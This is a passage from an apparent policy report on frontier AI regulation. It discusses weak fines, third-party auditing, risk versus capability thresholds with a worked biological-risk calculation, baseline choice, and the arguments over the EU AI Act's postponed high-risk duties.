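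The fines are unlikely to change this. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, California's highest fine for one violation, $1 million, is 0.005% of a year's revenue, while the EU's 3% fine would be $600 million. In the race models, a fine deters a developer only if it exceeds the gain from cutting corners, and being first with a leading model is probably worth far more than $1 million. Any effect of SB 53 on a large developer must come mostly from publicity and from the developer's own employees.

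Disclosure works only if outsiders can check what companies publish. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work, and that much of the relevant information must stay confidential. They propose giving independent auditors access to it, and define four levels of assurance. The lowest level matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and neither of the top two is feasible yet. A numerical limit would therefore be hard to enforce today even if a legislature chose one.

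### Why companies set limits on ability

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which they would consider a risk intolerable. They could define the thresholds by risk, model capabilities or other factors, and the leading companies have mostly chosen capabilities, which are easier to measure. Risk is harder to measure partly because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, governments know more about malicious actors and society's weak points, while companies know more about their models.

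Companies also apply capability thresholds differently. Ziosi and colleagues describe some as tripwires, where a model that reaches the threshold must not be released or developed further. Others require stricter safeguards at each higher level of ability. Two models reported as "below the threshold" are therefore not necessarily equally safe.

Koessler and colleagues make a case for stating the risk itself, partly because this helps companies treat different risks consistently. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and for biology may unknowingly be accepting a hundred times more expected deaths from one than from the other. If it expressed both in expected deaths, it could see the difference and adjust its safety budget. A risk threshold also makes it harder to carry out a risk assessment and then ignore the result.

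The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risks of advanced AI reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, the worst events are rare, and researchers don't fully understand why models fail. Koessler and colleagues accept this. To stop companies from exploiting the uncertainty, they suggest dividing a scenario into steps and asking different experts about each, so that no single expert can aim for a convenient total. A regulator can also make its own estimate.

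As a compromise, they propose that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A company that derived a capability threshold from a risk threshold would also consider expert judgement and established principles of safe design. If an estimate exceeded the risk threshold, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run further tests, instead of stopping automatically. This is sensible while estimates are poor, but it weakens their argument for fixing limits in advance, because a company could still persuade itself to accept a risk if the limit is only one consideration among several.

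Someone also has to choose the number. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice, and describe three methods that other industries use:

- Some regulators look at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving.
- Many copy a limit from another industry or country. The results vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances treats a yearly chance of one in a million as acceptable, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels requires one in 100 billion.
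- A few compare costs and benefits. Maritime regulators took the ratio of benefit to deaths from aviation, with airline revenue as the measure of benefit.

Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, because a company may earn little from a scientific discovery that helps everyone. But copying a risk limit from an industry with smaller benefits could also make AI rules too strict.

### From a tolerated harm to a capability limit

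A regulator using the method of Koessler and colleagues might decide that one AI system can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands of people. This figure is an invented example for this report.

1. The government estimates that there are 20 serious attempts a year worldwide, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of success without AI. The yearly risk is therefore about 0.2%.
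2. The system may raise this to 0.3%, so it may multiply an attempt's chance of success by no more than 1.5.
3. An attacker has to complete several stages. Suppose the system helps with only one of them, which novices complete 10% of the time without AI.
4. The capability limit is then a success rate of 15% at that stage.

The company can test this by giving two groups of novices a harmless task of similar difficulty, one group with the system and the other with only ordinary resources. If the group with the system succeeds more than 15% of the time, the company needs stronger safeguards before releasing it.

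The limit also depends on how much tests reveal, how many stages the system helps with, and how well safeguards work. If tests usually reveal only half of the help a system can give, the safety margin should lower the trigger from 15% to 12.5%. If the system helps equally with three stages that each have a 10% success rate, the improvements multiply, so the limit for each stage is only about 11.4%. If safeguards reliably deny help to 80% of attackers, however, the other 20% could reach a success rate of 35% before the total risk exceeded the limit.

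The number of attempts matters even more, and the company has almost no information about it.

| Serious attempts a year | Yearly risk without AI | Highest acceptable success rate at the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 15% |
| 200 | 2% | 10.5% |

If the regulator's guess is ten times too high or too low, the right capability limit could be anywhere from 10.5% to 60%. A 10.5% limit would stop almost any useful biology system, while a 60% limit would allow one that made novices six times more likely to succeed. This range illustrates the unreliability objection. But a company that picked 15% without the calculation would face the same uncertainty, and its critics could not see where the figure came from or which part to dispute.

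A capability test would need about 700 people in each group to distinguish a success rate of 15% from one of 10% with the usual statistical confidence, and more than 50,000 in each group to distinguish 10.5% from 10%. Companies therefore cannot use these tests to check the strictest limits and would have to rely on indirect evidence.

### How the baseline changes the result

The example measures the system against a world without AI, but a developer could instead compare it with a rival's model, and that choice can determine whether the system is acceptable. Suppose a rival's model already multiplies an attacker's chance of success by 1.5, and a new model would multiply it by 1.8. The new model adds 0.16 percentage points of yearly risk compared with no AI, which is over the limit of 0.1, but only 0.06 points compared with the rival's model, which is under it.

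Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which the industry's total risk rises unnoticed because companies' baselines differ and shift over time. Koessler and colleagues saw a worse possibility if the baseline included models that competitors were expected to release, because each company could then justify reckless behaviour by predicting that the others would be reckless. This would make the race from the earlier models part of how companies measure risk.

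A fixed baseline, such as the world before a certain date, would prevent this, but it would also hold a careful latecomer responsible for danger that others had already created. If a more dangerous model is freely available, blocking the latecomer's model protects nobody and deprives its customers of the benefits. A regulator could report risk against both a fixed baseline and a marginal one, which includes the models already available. It could use the first to limit the industry's total risk and the second to judge whether stopping a particular release would help.

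Companies also tend to judge each risk separately. If a model poses five independent risks of 0.9% each, each one passes a 1% limit, but the chance that at least one of the harms occurs is 4.4%. Article 9 avoids this in principle by requiring the overall remaining risk to be acceptable too. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies' frameworks usually give little or no guidance on how to combine risks. Adding up risks as different as a cyberattack and discrimination is difficult, but a company that keeps them separate is in effect assuming that the total doesn't matter.

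### Europe's delay as a test of over-regulation

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 9*. EU lawmakers postponed them through amendments known as the Omnibus, which entered into force six days before that deadline. Standalone systems, such as recruitment software, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to RadarFirst's *The EU's Latest AI Act Changes Signal a New Era*. The lawmakers also tightened the Act by banning systems designed to make intimate images of people without their consent.

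Supporters of the delay say Europe was about to over-regulate. In The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (2026), Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association DigitalEurope, argues that there is "no evidence of harm to warrant tight oversight" of industrial AI. She says manufacturers already struggle with existing rules, energy prices and tariffs, and that even a company with 50 workers could fall into the high-risk category. She also points out that Europe accounts for only 7.5% of global investment in AI.

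That last figure is weak evidence against the high-risk duties, because they had never applied. The duties may still have discouraged investors who expected them, but Europe's low share has other possible causes, including its energy prices and its smaller market for risky investments. The claim about harm may be true of factory software, but the high-risk category also includes systems that help decide who receives welfare. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a risk-scoring algorithm.

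The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had already published the €31 billion total in 2021, as the cost of the draft Act over five years. It relied on cost estimates from a study for the Commission, and researchers who worked on that study objected to how the Center had used them. They said the costs applied only to high-risk systems, and that only firms with none of the required practices in place would bear them in full. The Commission's own figure for the Omnibus is far smaller. It expected simpler paperwork for small and medium-sized firms to save at least €225 million a year, though this covers only part of the cost of complying.

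The cost estimate could not show that the rules were too strict even if it were correct, because it leaves out any harm they would prevent. If the Act did cost €31 billion over five years, a 16-month delay would save about €8 billion. The delay would benefit society only if the duties would have prevented less than €8 billion of harm in that time. The estimate also leaves out any extra sales to customers who would buy AI more readily if they trusted it.

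Better evidence on lost innovation comes from an earlier European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the law led about a third of apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half. This supports the worry that fixed compliance costs deter small developers. But the study did not put a value on the privacy people gained, so it can't show whether the law did more harm than good. The GDPR also applies to almost any app that handles personal data, whereas the AI Act limits its heaviest duties to certain uses. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) notes that the Act also offers small firms support and regulatory sandboxes, where they can test systems under supervision.

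A more practical cause of the delay was that the technical standards were late, so firms would have had to meet duties whose details nobody had finished writing. This is a good reason to wait, but it concerns the clarity of the rules rather than their strictness. A firm that doesn't know what the law requires may overspend on precautions or abandon a useful product, even if the eventual standard is lenient.

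When lawmakers postponed the duties, they assumed firms would use the extra time to prepare. Some will, but others may expect another delay and do nothing, especially if they saw competitors gain nothing by preparing early. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A developer therefore has a reason to release a system before December 2027 and then avoid major design changes, including some that would make it safer.

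The new dates will allow a rough test of the over-regulation claim. From December 2027 to August 2028, the duties will apply to standalone systems but not to AI inside regulated products. If the rules are as damaging as their critics say, launches of standalone systems should fall relative to launches of regulated products containing AI. Researchers would have to account for firms that rushed to release products before the deadline, and for differences between the two markets. They would also need to count complaints, accidents and wrongful decisions in both groups, because launch numbers alone would not show whether the rules reduced harm.
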